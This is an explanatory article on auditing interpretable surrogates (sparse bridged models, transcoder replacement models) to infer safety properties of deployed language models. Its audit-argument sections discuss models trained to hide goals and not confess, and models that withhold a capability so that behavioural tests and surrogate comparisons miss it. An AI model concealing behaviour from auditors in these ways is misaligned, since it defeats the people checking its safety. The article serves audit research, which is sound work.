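# Auditing interpretable surrogate models in place of deployed AI systems

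## What it means to audit a surrogate

An audit of an AI system is an independent check of whether claims about its safety are true. In an audit of a surrogate, the auditor examines one model, the surrogate, to learn about the behaviour of another, the target. The surrogate is more interpretable than the target, meaning that a person can more easily follow how it arrives at its outputs. In an audit of a product, the target is the model that the developer has deployed. Researchers propose auditing a surrogate because the internal workings of the most capable language models are very hard to understand. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should have secure access to non-public information, including the internals of models, but an auditor with full access to a model's parameters can still be unable to work out what they do.

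An auditor must say whether a deployed language model ever pursues a hidden goal, such as a secret loyalty to one government. She can send the model prompts and read the replies, but she either has no access to its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, or can see them but can't interpret them. The developer offers her a surrogate, a second model that gives much the same answers and whose workings a person can trace. She traces them and finds no such goal. What can she now certify about the deployed model?

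Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built laboratory versions of her problem in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 variants of one open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, and then trained the variants not to confess. A language model acting as an automated investigator questioned each variant and submitted ten guesses. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only use ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many varied prompts. Tools that look inside the network helped with some variants but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. The investigator was a small model, and a stronger one might do better, but the result shows why auditors want more than conversation and why current methods of reading the target directly do not yet satisfy them.

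### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes from a prompt, change with the prompt.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack two kinds of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, while multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers transform the information at each position separately. Both kinds add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which all later layers take as input. If h is the residual stream entering a block, the attention layer turns it into h′ = h + Attn(h), and the MLP layer turns that into h′ + MLP(h′). Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can ask how much each component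 contributed to the output. A circuit is a small set of connected components said to carry out one behaviour, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string in a computer program.

Circuits are hard to find in ordinary networks, and the usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron mixes several. A neuron might respond to legal language, a chemical term and the end of a list, so no single label fits it. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, since mixed neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to represent each concept separately. Whatever its cause, the mixing prevents anyone from understanding the network by reading it neuron by neuron.

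The difference between two models' outputs is commonly measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. For a target distribution p and a surrogate distribution q, it is the sum over all tokens t of p(t) · log(p(t)/q(t)). If the target gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and the surrogate gives 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.037 (using natural logarithms). Researchers usually average this number over many prompts.

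### Why a surrogate tempts

An ordinary network is dense, meaning that almost all its weights are nonzero. Researchers can instead train a weight-sparse model, in which nearly all weights are exactly zero and each neuron has few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted text about equally well, and found that the circuits for simple programming tasks were roughly 16 times smaller in the sparse one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had an interpretation that held up on fresh text, against about 1% in a comparable dense model.

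Gao and colleagues found that making a model of fixed size sparser, and so easier to read, makes it worse at predicting text. Sparse models also need far more computation than dense models of the same ability. Some argue for deploying the readable model anyway, but a developer who wants the strongest product will deploy the dense one. A surrogate seems to avoid this choice, since the developer can deploy the dense model while the auditor reads the sparse one.

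Auditors also use surrogates because companies keep the internals of most commercial models secret. Outsiders can reach these models only through an interface that returns text and, at best, the probabilities of a few likely tokens, so they can investigate a model's mechanism only by studying a surrogate. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) use the term "surrogate problem" for the question of when measurements on an open model support claims about a closed one.

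The surrogates under discussion are of three kinds:

- A weight-sparse model can be coupled to a dense target through bridges, trained pairs of maps that translate the activations of one model into those of the other at a given layer.
- A replacement model is the target itself with its MLP layers swapped for transcoders, wide layers that reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input while only a few of their units are active at a time.
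- A distilled student is a separate model that learns to imitate the target's outputs, with the target as its teacher.

### The audit argument

To get from the readable model to the deployed one, the auditor needs an argument, and in its general form it runs as follows.

1. Inspection shows that the surrogate has safety property P.
2. The surrogate matches the target in every respect on which P depends.
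3. The target examined, and the inputs considered, are those of actual use.

Therefore the deployed system has P.

The conclusion follows if all three premises hold. People who expect surrogates to be useful think auditors can make the premises hold for properties that matter. Gao and colleagues propose training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important range of tasks, such as deception or goal-seeking, and suggest that it could be a valuable tool for safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). Barez and colleagues raise the "proxy fidelity problem": two networks can produce the same output through different internal mechanisms, so a mechanism missing from the surrogate may still be present in the target. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the more general mistake of treating a simplified unit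 of analysis as enough to assess the whole. Surrogates are deliberately simplified, and premises 2 and 3 are meant to guard against this mistake.

Premise 1 is less secure than the word "readable" suggests, because the weight-level results above leave at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models without a robust interpretation. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no deception circuit, but the circuit is in the other 70%. They recommend that auditors state their coverage and claim no more than it supports, for example that "no deception circuit was found" among the highest-scoring components.

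Property P also needs careful wording, because "pursues a hidden goal" can mean more than one thing. An auditor can make P a statement about outputs ("it never recommends one government's interests while denying that it does so") or about mechanism ("no internal representation of such a loyalty influences its answers"). The two versions depend on different features of the target and call for different evidence. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that deceptive behaviour does not by itself reveal an objective intrinsic to the model, because training, the prompt or the surrounding software may have supplied an objective that already explains the behaviour.

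Premise 2 is hard to pin down because of that dependence. Two models can agree in their outputs on a stated set of inputs (output fidelity), in which parts of the input drive those outputs (attribution fidelity), or in the internal steps between input and output (mechanistic faithfulness). Chlenski and colleagues argue that any measure of fidelity applies only to a particular claim and dataset, so no single score makes a surrogate faithful in general. A small experiment in *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), a work on auditing classifiers for fairness, supports this. A student model trained to imitate a hate-speech classifier's scores matched them closely after a few hundred queries, but it needed substantially more training data to reproduce the fairness measure under audit, which P depended on.

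Premise 3 concerns the difference between a model's weights and a deployed product. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, distinguishes the bare model from the deployed system, which also includes the prompt template, the tools, the surrounding software and the procedure for picking tokens from the model's probabilities. Changing any of these gives a different system. Some AuditBench variants, for example, learned their behaviour from documents about a fictitious assistant, and the researchers report that this training was enough to induce the behaviour when a prompt told the model to act as that assistant. An auditor who studied the same weights without that prompt would be studying a different system. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, cautions that a result from a single test does not automatically carry over to settings with other tools or incentives.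 Brundage and colleagues note that an accurate conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks as developers change their systems, and they want every finding to include the conditions under which it remains valid. An update to the target can therefore break its match with an unchanged surrogate.

### Present, rare, absent

How strong premise 2 must be depends on whether the auditor wants to claim that a behaviour is present, rare, or absent.

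A claim of presence needs only one example from the target. If the surrogate contains a circuit that makes it favour a certain government whenever a prompt mentions a trade dispute, the auditor can write such prompts and send them to the target. If the target shows the behaviour, its own output is the evidence for the claim, and the quality of the surrogate no longer matters. If it doesn't, the auditor has lost some time, so Premise 2 only has to be true often enough to make the surrogate's leads worth following.

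To support a claim that a behaviour is rare, the surrogate must match the target closely, and the auditor must know how closely. Two models are discordant on a prompt if one shows the behaviour and the other does not. The target's rate of the behaviour is at most the surrogate's rate plus the rate of discordance, with all rates taken over the prompts of actual use. If inspection shows that the surrogate misbehaves on one prompt in 100,000, but the two models are discordant on one in 1,000, the auditor can conclude only that the target misbehaves on at most about one prompt in 1,000. Inspecting the surrogate more thoroughly would barely lower this bound, because almost all of it comes from the discordance.

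Measuring very low discordance by sampling takes many prompts. If n randomly chosen prompts produce no discordance, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million prompts. An auditor who has scored the target's replies to that many prompts has already measured the target's own rate directly, so the surrogate adds nothing. The surrogate helps only if there is reason to expect it to agree with the target on prompts that nobody has run, and the most likely reason is that they share a mechanism.

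Average measures of fidelity are a poor substitute because rare events barely change them. A KL divergence of 10 on one prompt in a million raises the average by only 0.00001, far less than the 0.037 from an ordinary disagreement between probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The same caution applies to good results outside language. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model used only queries to build surrogates for 32 clinical prediction models, most of which had planted flaws. On average, the surrogates differed from the audited models by 0.126 in log-odds, or about three percentage points for a patient with a 50% risk. The models therefore agreed closely for typical patients, but the average could miss a flaw that affects only a handful of them.

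A claim of absence is the most demanding kind, because it covers every input in the stated scope. The inference fails if the target misbehaves on even one prompt where the surrogate does not, and no average or sample can rule out such a prompt. Safety assessments nevertheless contain claims of absence. For example, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 has a subsection headed "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals". Anthropic made a weaker kind of claim about Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, when it called the model its most aligned to date on an automated behavioural audit. That claim ranks models on a test and does not rule out misbehaviour that the test missed.

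Auditors look to readable models in large part because of a known weakness in behavioural tests. Barez and colleagues observe that these tests can only confirm that a capability is present, whereas mechanistic analysis might in principle verify that it is absent. Mahran formalises this weakness by describing agents in terms of which inputs they treat as different. An agent that draws finer distinctions than its evaluator can ignore the extra ones and answer exactly as a less discerning agent would, and the evaluator cannot tell the two apart. Since an agent cannot fake a distinction it lacks, behavioural tests can show that a model draws a distinction, but they cannot show that it lacks one unless the model cooperates. The theorems describe idealised agents that carry no memory from one test to the next, and they concern the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for a capability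 but does not guarantee it.

Even so, the result creates a difficulty for surrogates. An auditor might establish by inspection that the surrogate lacks some dangerous capability, but support premise 2 only by comparing the two models' outputs. If the target has the capability and does not show it during the comparison, its outputs will still match the surrogate's. The claim about the target therefore still rests on behaviour, with the limit that the auditor was trying to escape. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 faces the same gap without using a surrogate, and addresses it by arguing separately that the model is unable to undermine the assessment of its alignment. To report that a target lacks a capability based on a surrogate, an auditor needs either a comparable argument about the target or evidence for premise 2 from inside both models.

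## Weight-sparse models bridged to a dense model

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train a weight-sparse model together with bridges to an existing dense model, so that either model can take over from the other partway through a computation. The bridges are an attempt to provide evidence from inside both the surrogate and the target. Most of the team's results, however, come from sparse models that are not bridged to a dense model. These results show how readable such a surrogate could be.

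### Training with few weights

The sparse models are transformers similar to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and are trained to predict Python code. After every training step, the procedure keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The model starts dense, and the share of weights kept shrinks over the first half of training. Zeroed weights still receive updates, so a weight can return if an update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The procedure also limits activations at certain points in the model, keeping about one in four at each.

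With so few connections, each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream (the numbers that make up the stream at each token position). Spreading a concept over many channels would require more connections than the model has, so training pushes the model to store each concept in a few places. In the experiments, making the model wider without adding nonzero weights made it both better at predicting code and easier to interpret.

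### From a sparse model to a circuit

To measure how interpretable a model is, the team wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing Python code. In one task, the model must follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable holds a set and with "+=" if it holds a string. For each task, the team looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it.

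They describe the model as a graph. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel, and an edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. A pruning algorithm learns which nodes to switch off, balancing errors on the task against the number of nodes left. It switches a node off by mean ablation, which fixes the node at its average activation over the training data, so it carries no information about the prompt. The circuit is the smallest set of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15, which is the loss of a model that always gives the correct continuation a probability of about 86%. When the researchers instead switched off only the circuit, the model became much worse at the task. The roughly 16-fold difference in size between sparse and dense circuits comes from pruning both kinds of model this way and averaging over the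 tasks.

The clearest example is the circuit that closes a string. Python strings can open with a single or a double quotation mark and must close with the same kind, so the model has to remember which one it saw. The circuit does this in two steps:

1. An early MLP layer computes two numbers at the opening quotation mark. One, the "quote detector", is positive for either kind of mark. The other, the "quote type classifier", is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
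2. A later attention head copies the quote type to the end of the string. An attention head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position, and copies "values" mostly from the positions that match best. Here the key is the quote detector and the value is the quote type. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head copies from the opening quotation mark, and the sign of what it copies determines which closing mark the model predicts.

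The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and does the task almost perfectly. Even so, the account simplifies slightly. When the team replaced the query by a constant on all the training data, the model's loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, about 18% of the rise from removing the query altogether. (A nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural.)

An auditor needs to know what these components do on other text too. The two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The researchers are optimistic that someone could trace such a circuit without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about a circuit that counts how deeply Python lists are nested. Its six channels have 283 edges, and the components they left out of their simplified description have another 1,217. They interpreted three circuits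 by hand, which they chose because the circuits seemed simple, and each one took a researcher about a day.

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori used his own code to repeat the main experiments on models trained on short children's stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense model on two tasks that involved matching pronouns to names. On the third task, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and by a smaller margin. His results support the claim about circuit size, but he also found that a pruned circuit can misrepresent the sparse model it came from.

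### Reading one weight at a time

Pruning starts from a task, so it explains only behaviour that someone has thought to ask about. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim started from single weights and asked on which text each one matters. They removed a weight, found the token positions where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write 100 candidate descriptions of those positions as short Python functions. To score a description f, they removed the weight everywhere except where f holds and computed

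recovery(f) = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / ΔCE

Here CE₀ is the loss of the intact model, CE_f is the loss when the weight is active only where f holds, and ΔCE is the rise in loss from removing the weight everywhere. If f captures when the weight matters, recovery is close to 1, and keeping the weight only where f does not hold should recover almost nothing. A weight passed if the first figure was at least 0.75, the second was at most 0.25, and f covered no more than half of all positions. One weight in the OpenAI model matters only at the Python keywords "import" and "from". Keeping it only at those keywords recovered all of the lost performance, and keeping it only elsewhere recovered none.

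A description can fit one sample of text by chance, so the researchers tested each description on ten fresh samples and counted a weight only if its average score was reliably high.

| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | Weights that pass reliably on fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python code) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (children's stories) | 21.4% | 9.6% |
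| Drori's dense model (children's stories) | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small dense model (general text) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

On fresh text, nearly all the apparent interpretability of the dense models disappeared, as did more than half of that of the sparse ones. Sparse models did better among the weights with the largest effect on loss, about a quarter of which passed reliably. The researchers regard their rates as a lower bound, because the Python functions can test only which tokens are nearby, not ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". A weight that mattered only when the model was misleading someone would probably count as uninterpretable. Even a reliable description covers only when a weight matters, not what it computes or contributes to a decision, and nobody has checked whether the descriptions hold on text unlike the training data.

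### How a bridge works

An auditor who studies a sparse model in place of a dense one needs a reason to think that the two work alike, however readable the sparse model is. Gao and colleagues provide some evidence by showing that the tokens a sparse model predicts poorly are largely the ones a separately trained dense model predicts poorly. The correlation is about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random weights. But this shows a similarity only in outputs, and comparisons of circuits are less encouraging.

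Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of a transformer with about 416 million weights to predict steps in short logical proofs. They compared the circuits of the dense version with those of a version in which 75% of the weights were zero. Groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than randomly chosen groups would. The most important attention heads seemed to overlap a great deal, but the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties between equally important heads at random. An auditor therefore can't assume that a circuit from a separately trained sparse model also exists in the dense one. Low overlap does not prove that the two models use different mechanisms, however, because the result depends so much on how one compares them.

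Bridges are meant to create the correspondence during training. Each sublayer (an attention or MLP layer) has a bridge before it, made up of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder estimates the sparse model's residual stream from the dense model's, using a linear map followed by a step that keeps only the largest values. The decoder is a linear map in the other direction.

Let dᵢ and sᵢ be the residual streams of the dense and sparse models just before sublayer i, and let fᵢ and gᵢ be the encoder and decoder at that point. Let y be the dense model's output probabilities. Let D≥ᵢ be the part of the dense model from sublayer i to the output, and S≥ᵢ the same part of the sparse model. Training reduces three losses in addition to the usual loss for predicting text.

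The normalised squared error measures how well each bridge translates activations in both directions. Normalising scales the error to the size of the activations:

L_NMSE = Σᵢ [ NMSE(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ) ]

The dense-to-sparse loss comes from running the dense model up to sublayer i, translating its activations, and letting the sparse model finish. It is the KL divergence between the dense model's own output and the output of this hybrid:

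L_d→s = Σᵢ KL( y, S≥ᵢ(fᵢ(dᵢ)) )

The sparse-to-dense loss does the same with the sparse model first and the dense model second:

L_s→d = Σᵢ KL( y, D≥ᵢ(gᵢ(sᵢ)) )

The two KL losses penalise errors in the activations according to how much they worsen predictions. Squared error alone would not be enough, because a small error can have a large effect on the output if it affects something that later layers depend on.

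### What the losses leave unchecked

Every hybrid in the two KL losses switches between the sparse and dense models once. Gao and colleagues write that they would ideally train on all 2^L combinations that come from choosing the sparse or dense version separately at each of L sublayers. They describe the two losses as a first-order approximation to this. A 4-layer transformer has eight sublayers and so 256 combinations. Two of these use a single model throughout, 14 switch exactly once, and the other 240 switch at least twice, so the KL losses do not cover them.

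The untested combinations include replacing a single sublayer in the middle of the dense model, which requires switching to the sparse model and back. This would be the most direct test of whether one sparse sublayer does the same job as its dense counterpart. With only one switch, the sparse model supplies either everything before the switch or everything after it, so one of its sublayers can offset a mistake in another. Real bridges also leave some error, and single-switch tests do not show how the errors combine over several switches. If the translation were perfect, a path could switch any number of times and still reach the same activations, so the lack of multi-switch tests would not matter.

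Even training on all 2^L combinations would compare the models only on the training data, and only at the boundaries between sublayers. Two MLP layers can turn the same input into the same output through different neurons. The losses are also averages, so a rarely active feature of the dense model has almost no effect on them.

### Steering the dense model through a bridge

If a bridge works, changing a meaningful part of the sparse model should translate into a change with the same meaning in the dense model. The OpenAI team tested this in two experiments on the same 4-layer dense model, each using a different 4-layer sparse model. In both, they pruned the sparse model to find its circuit for a task and picked one important channel that seemed to represent something recognisable.

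They then ran the sparse model on two versions of a prompt and recorded the channel's activation at each token t, giving aₜ for the prompt in use and a′ₜ for the alternative. To the dense model's activations at that token, they added

α · (a′ₜ − aₜ) · w

where w is the direction in the dense model that the bridge assigns to the channel, rescaled to allow for the different sizes of the two models' activations. The steering strength α runs from 0, for no change, to 1, for the full difference between the prompts.

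In the string experiment, the channel was a quote type classifier just before the last attention layer, in a circuit that resembled the one described above. The researchers gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark and steered the channel towards its value for a single quotation mark. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.

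The other experiment used the fact that a Python line such as "while True" ends in a colon but "return True" does not. Just before the last MLP layer, the sparse model had a channel that was strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", all of which end in a colon. The researchers gave the dense model code ending in "return True" and steered the channel towards its value for "while True". The dense model became more likely to predict a colon and less likely to start a new line, but the effect was weaker than in the experiment on strings. The researchers describe the result as consistent with a partial edit of what the dense model represents.

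These experiments are evidence that the bridges preserve some meaning between the two models, because the team chose the channels by reading the sparse model and the dense model responded as they predicted. This gives an auditor a useful lead when the claim is that the dense model has a feature. But each experiment tests one hand-picked channel at one layer. Changing the quote type changes the dense model's answer, although this doesn't show that the dense model works out the quote type in the same way as the sparse one, or that it has no other way of closing strings. The tests also go only from features of the sparse model to the dense model. To claim that the dense model lacks a feature, an auditor would need to know whether every relevant feature of the dense model has a counterpart in the sparse one.

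The 16-fold reduction in circuit size and the three circuits traced by hand come from sparse models trained on their own, so they are weaker evidence that a bridged model is readable. A bridged model has to match the dense model's activations as well as predict text, and this extra requirement could make it harder to read.

Researchers have followed up on the bridges much less than on the sparse models themselves. Gao and colleagues still called their results on dense models preliminary when the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Drori's code includes bridge training, but his published experiments concern pruning. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user asher577 has released *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625*, a two-layer sparse model with bridges to a small dense model of Drori's. About 1.6% of the sparse model's weights are nonzero, and it was trained on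 three billion tokens of children's stories. Its description lists these settings but includes no measure of how well the two models agree.

### The cost of sparsity

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. If that ratio held for a dense model that cost $100 million to train, an equally capable sparse model would cost $10 billion to $100 billion.

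Part of the problem is hardware. The chips that train language models are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and nonzero weights scattered through a matrix do not form such blocks. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its units for dense matrix multiplication, but only about 60 trillion on its other units. The researchers expect better software to help, but they argue that even specialised chips could not make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones, because the wiring that sends each weight to its place takes up room on the chip. Training is also inefficient in other ways. For example, many neurons stop being active, and the algorithm still computes updates for weights that it will set to zero.

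Size is a separate limit. The team has had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and they conclude that their method cannot fully interpret a frontier model. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Gao and colleagues write that they mainly hope to one day train a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. Researchers might find patterns in it that also occur in dense models, and so learn what to look for there. This would be general research, and an auditor would still have to find those patterns in the target model.

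Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, try to get readable parts without training a weight-sparse model, because of the cost and the risk that it will differ from the dense model. They rewrite the dense model's own weight matrices as products of two sparse matrices and look for circuits in the result. Their code, *Sparse Weight Decomposition*, covers all 48 weight matrices in the body of GPT-2 Small and single matrices in models of up to three billion parameters.

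Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, leave the weights dense and limit activations instead, so that only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer are active at a time. They then trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one whose neurons they could already interpret, which is the opposite direction from a bridge. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. The model is tiny and limited to children's stories, but a dense layer made this way could be a useful test for bridges, since researchers could check a bridge's translation against the known sparse layer.

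### Bridging only what matters

The other way to save computation is to explain less of the target. Gao and colleagues therefore propose bridging a sparse model only on narrow tasks, such as deception or refusal, for use in safety cases. They accept that this might not let anyone reverse-engineer a frontier model's behaviour.

They have not tried narrow bridging, but their other experiments suggest how it might work. A developer would collect prompts on which the target could gain by deceiving the user, and train a sparse model and bridges on them. Researchers would prune the sparse model to find the circuit that separates honest answers from deceptive ones. They would then steer the target through the bridge, as in the experiment on quotation marks, and check whether its answers changed as expected from the circuit. If they did, the developer could cite a mechanism in the safety case as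 well as a record of good behaviour.

However, a narrow set of prompts does not guarantee a small circuit. In a comment on Gao and colleagues' announcement, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale, since the circuitry for a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involves much more than two neurons and two attention channels. A model that misleads someone about their taxes has to know about taxes and guess what the person believes. A sparse model that must match its outputs needs much of the same knowledge, so narrowing the prompts could shrink the circuit less than expected.

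The choice of prompts creates a harder problem, because if the target behaves honestly on all of them, its outputs don't train the sparse model to reproduce how it deceives. The bridges help somewhat, because the squared-error loss also compares activations. If the target represents the fact that it could get away with a lie but doesn't lie, the loss puts some pressure on the sparse model to represent that fact too, which comparing outputs could not do. But if the target's mechanisms for deception are active only on prompts outside the chosen range, the sparse model can match the target on every training prompt without containing any of those mechanisms.

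## Replacement models built from transcoders

A bridged sparse model is a complete second network that has to be trained. A replacement model reuses most of the target and substitutes transcoders only for the MLP layers. Building one requires the target's weights and activations, so outsiders who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't do it.

### Transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, set out to make it easier to trace circuits through MLP layers. A concept usually involves a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so following it through a layer means keeping track of all of them. A transcoder leaves only a few active units to follow. If x is the input to an MLP layer, its transcoder computes

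z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrices W and the vectors b come from training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one unit, known as a feature. A feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines how strongly it responds to x, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training reduces

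L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the activations, and it pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy of the layer.

One feature in GPT-2 Small responded most to word endings such as "kowski" and "chenko", which occur in Eastern European surnames. The researchers also looked at 50 random features from a transcoder for another small model and found an interpretable pattern in 41.

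Transcoders also make it easy to calculate how one feature affects another. At a single token position, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. Only the activation changes with the prompt, since the dot product depends only on the weights.

### Cross-layer transcoders

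Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe Anthropic's version of the method. They use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Let x_k be the residual stream at layer k, and a_k the activations of the features that read from it:

a_k = JumpReLU(W_enc,k x_k)

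JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ is then

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec(k→ℓ) a_k

At layer 3, for example, the output adds up what the features of layers 1, 2 and 3 write there, and each pair of layers has its own decoder matrix. The loss again combines reconstruction and sparsity:

L = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,ℓ,i‖ · a_ℓ,i)

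Here y_ℓ is the target's own MLP output, i indexes the features of a layer, and W_dec,ℓ,i concatenates all the decoder vectors of feature i. Because tanh levels off, the penalty increases little when the activation of an already strongly active feature grows.

A cross-layer transcoder makes circuits shorter because its features can write to several layers. Language models often strengthen the same piece of information in layer after layer. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders with one set of features per layer produced a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer. In a pair of graphs for a single prompt, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with the ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder. But the target model may do this work over several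 layers, in which case the shorter circuit reaches the same answer by a different computation.

Training a cross-layer transcoder takes far less compute than training a sparse model as capable as the target. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100 chip for a two-billion-parameter model and about 3,800 hours for a nine-billion-parameter one. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, includes a demonstration in which eight H100s trained a cross-layer transcoder for a one-billion-parameter model in 17 hours.

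### The full replacement model

In a full replacement model, transcoders supply every MLP output. The attention layers work as usual, computing their own attention patterns (the weights that determine how much each position takes from each earlier one). The replacement model predicts the next token for any prompt without input from the target model, so an auditor can compare the two models on new prompts.

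This is a hard test for the transcoders because they were trained on activations from the target. If the first transcoder makes a small error, the next receives an input that the target would not have produced. Its own error adds to the first, so the difference can grow from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues found the gap between the two models large enough that they do most of their analysis on the local replacement model instead.

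### The local replacement model

A local replacement model applies to a single prompt. To build one, researchers do the following:

1. They run the target on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the output of every MLP layer, and the denominators that its normalisation steps use to rescale activations.
2. They freeze the attention patterns and denominators at the recorded values, so the model no longer computes them.
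3. They put transcoders in place of the MLP layers and add an error term at every layer and token position. The error term is the recorded MLP output minus the transcoder's output.

The local model matches the target exactly on that prompt. Both models start from the same input, and frozen attention moves the same information between positions. If the MLP output is y and the transcoder produces ŷ, the error term is e = y − ŷ, so the local model adds ŷ + e = y to the residual stream, just as the target does. The next layer therefore starts from the same activations, as does every later layer, so the outputs are the same.

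This argument does not depend on how good the transcoders are. If they output zero everywhere, the error terms would equal the MLP outputs and the match would still be perfect, although the features would explain nothing.

For the same reason, the match is no evidence that the local model will agree with the target on any other prompt. Suppose an MLP layer outputs a single number. On the chosen prompt, the MLP outputs 5 and the transcoder outputs 3, so the error term is 2. On another prompt, the MLP outputs 1 and the transcoder outputs 4. The local model still adds the error term of 2, so it outputs 6 instead of 1. Researchers can calculate a new error term for the second prompt only by running the target on it, which already gives them the target's answer. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may diverge from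 it elsewhere.

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) used the same construction for the image generator FLUX.1. FLUX.1 turns noise into a picture over several steps, so they had to fix the step as well as the prompt. They also stored a correction for rounding differences in the attention layers, so the exact match depends partly on stored corrections.

### Reading an attribution graph

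Researchers freeze attention and normalisation because this makes the effects of features on one another simple to add up. With those parts fixed and transcoders in place of the MLP layers, everything between two features is addition and multiplication by constants. Feature s therefore contributes

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

to feature t, where a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the total weight of all direct paths between them. The contributions to t add up to its input before the threshold (apart from a constant).

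An attribution graph shows these contributions for one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens, and its edges are the values A(s→t). A full graph can have millions of edges, so software removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. With Anthropic's default settings, the pruned graph has about a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

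In one example, Anthropic's 18-layer research model received the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completed the acronym with "DAG". Tracing the graph back from that token leads first to features that promote "DAG" itself, then to features that promote acronyms with a D, an A or a G in the right place, and finally to features that respond to the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Other features respond to the text being partway through an acronym, after the N. The researchers manually grouped features that played the same role, such as three that respond to "digital" in different contexts.

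The graph is a hypothesis about the target, and researchers test it by changing features in the target itself. The measured effect can depend heavily on the transcoder. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports that the effect varied by more than six orders of magnitude between cross-layer transcoders.

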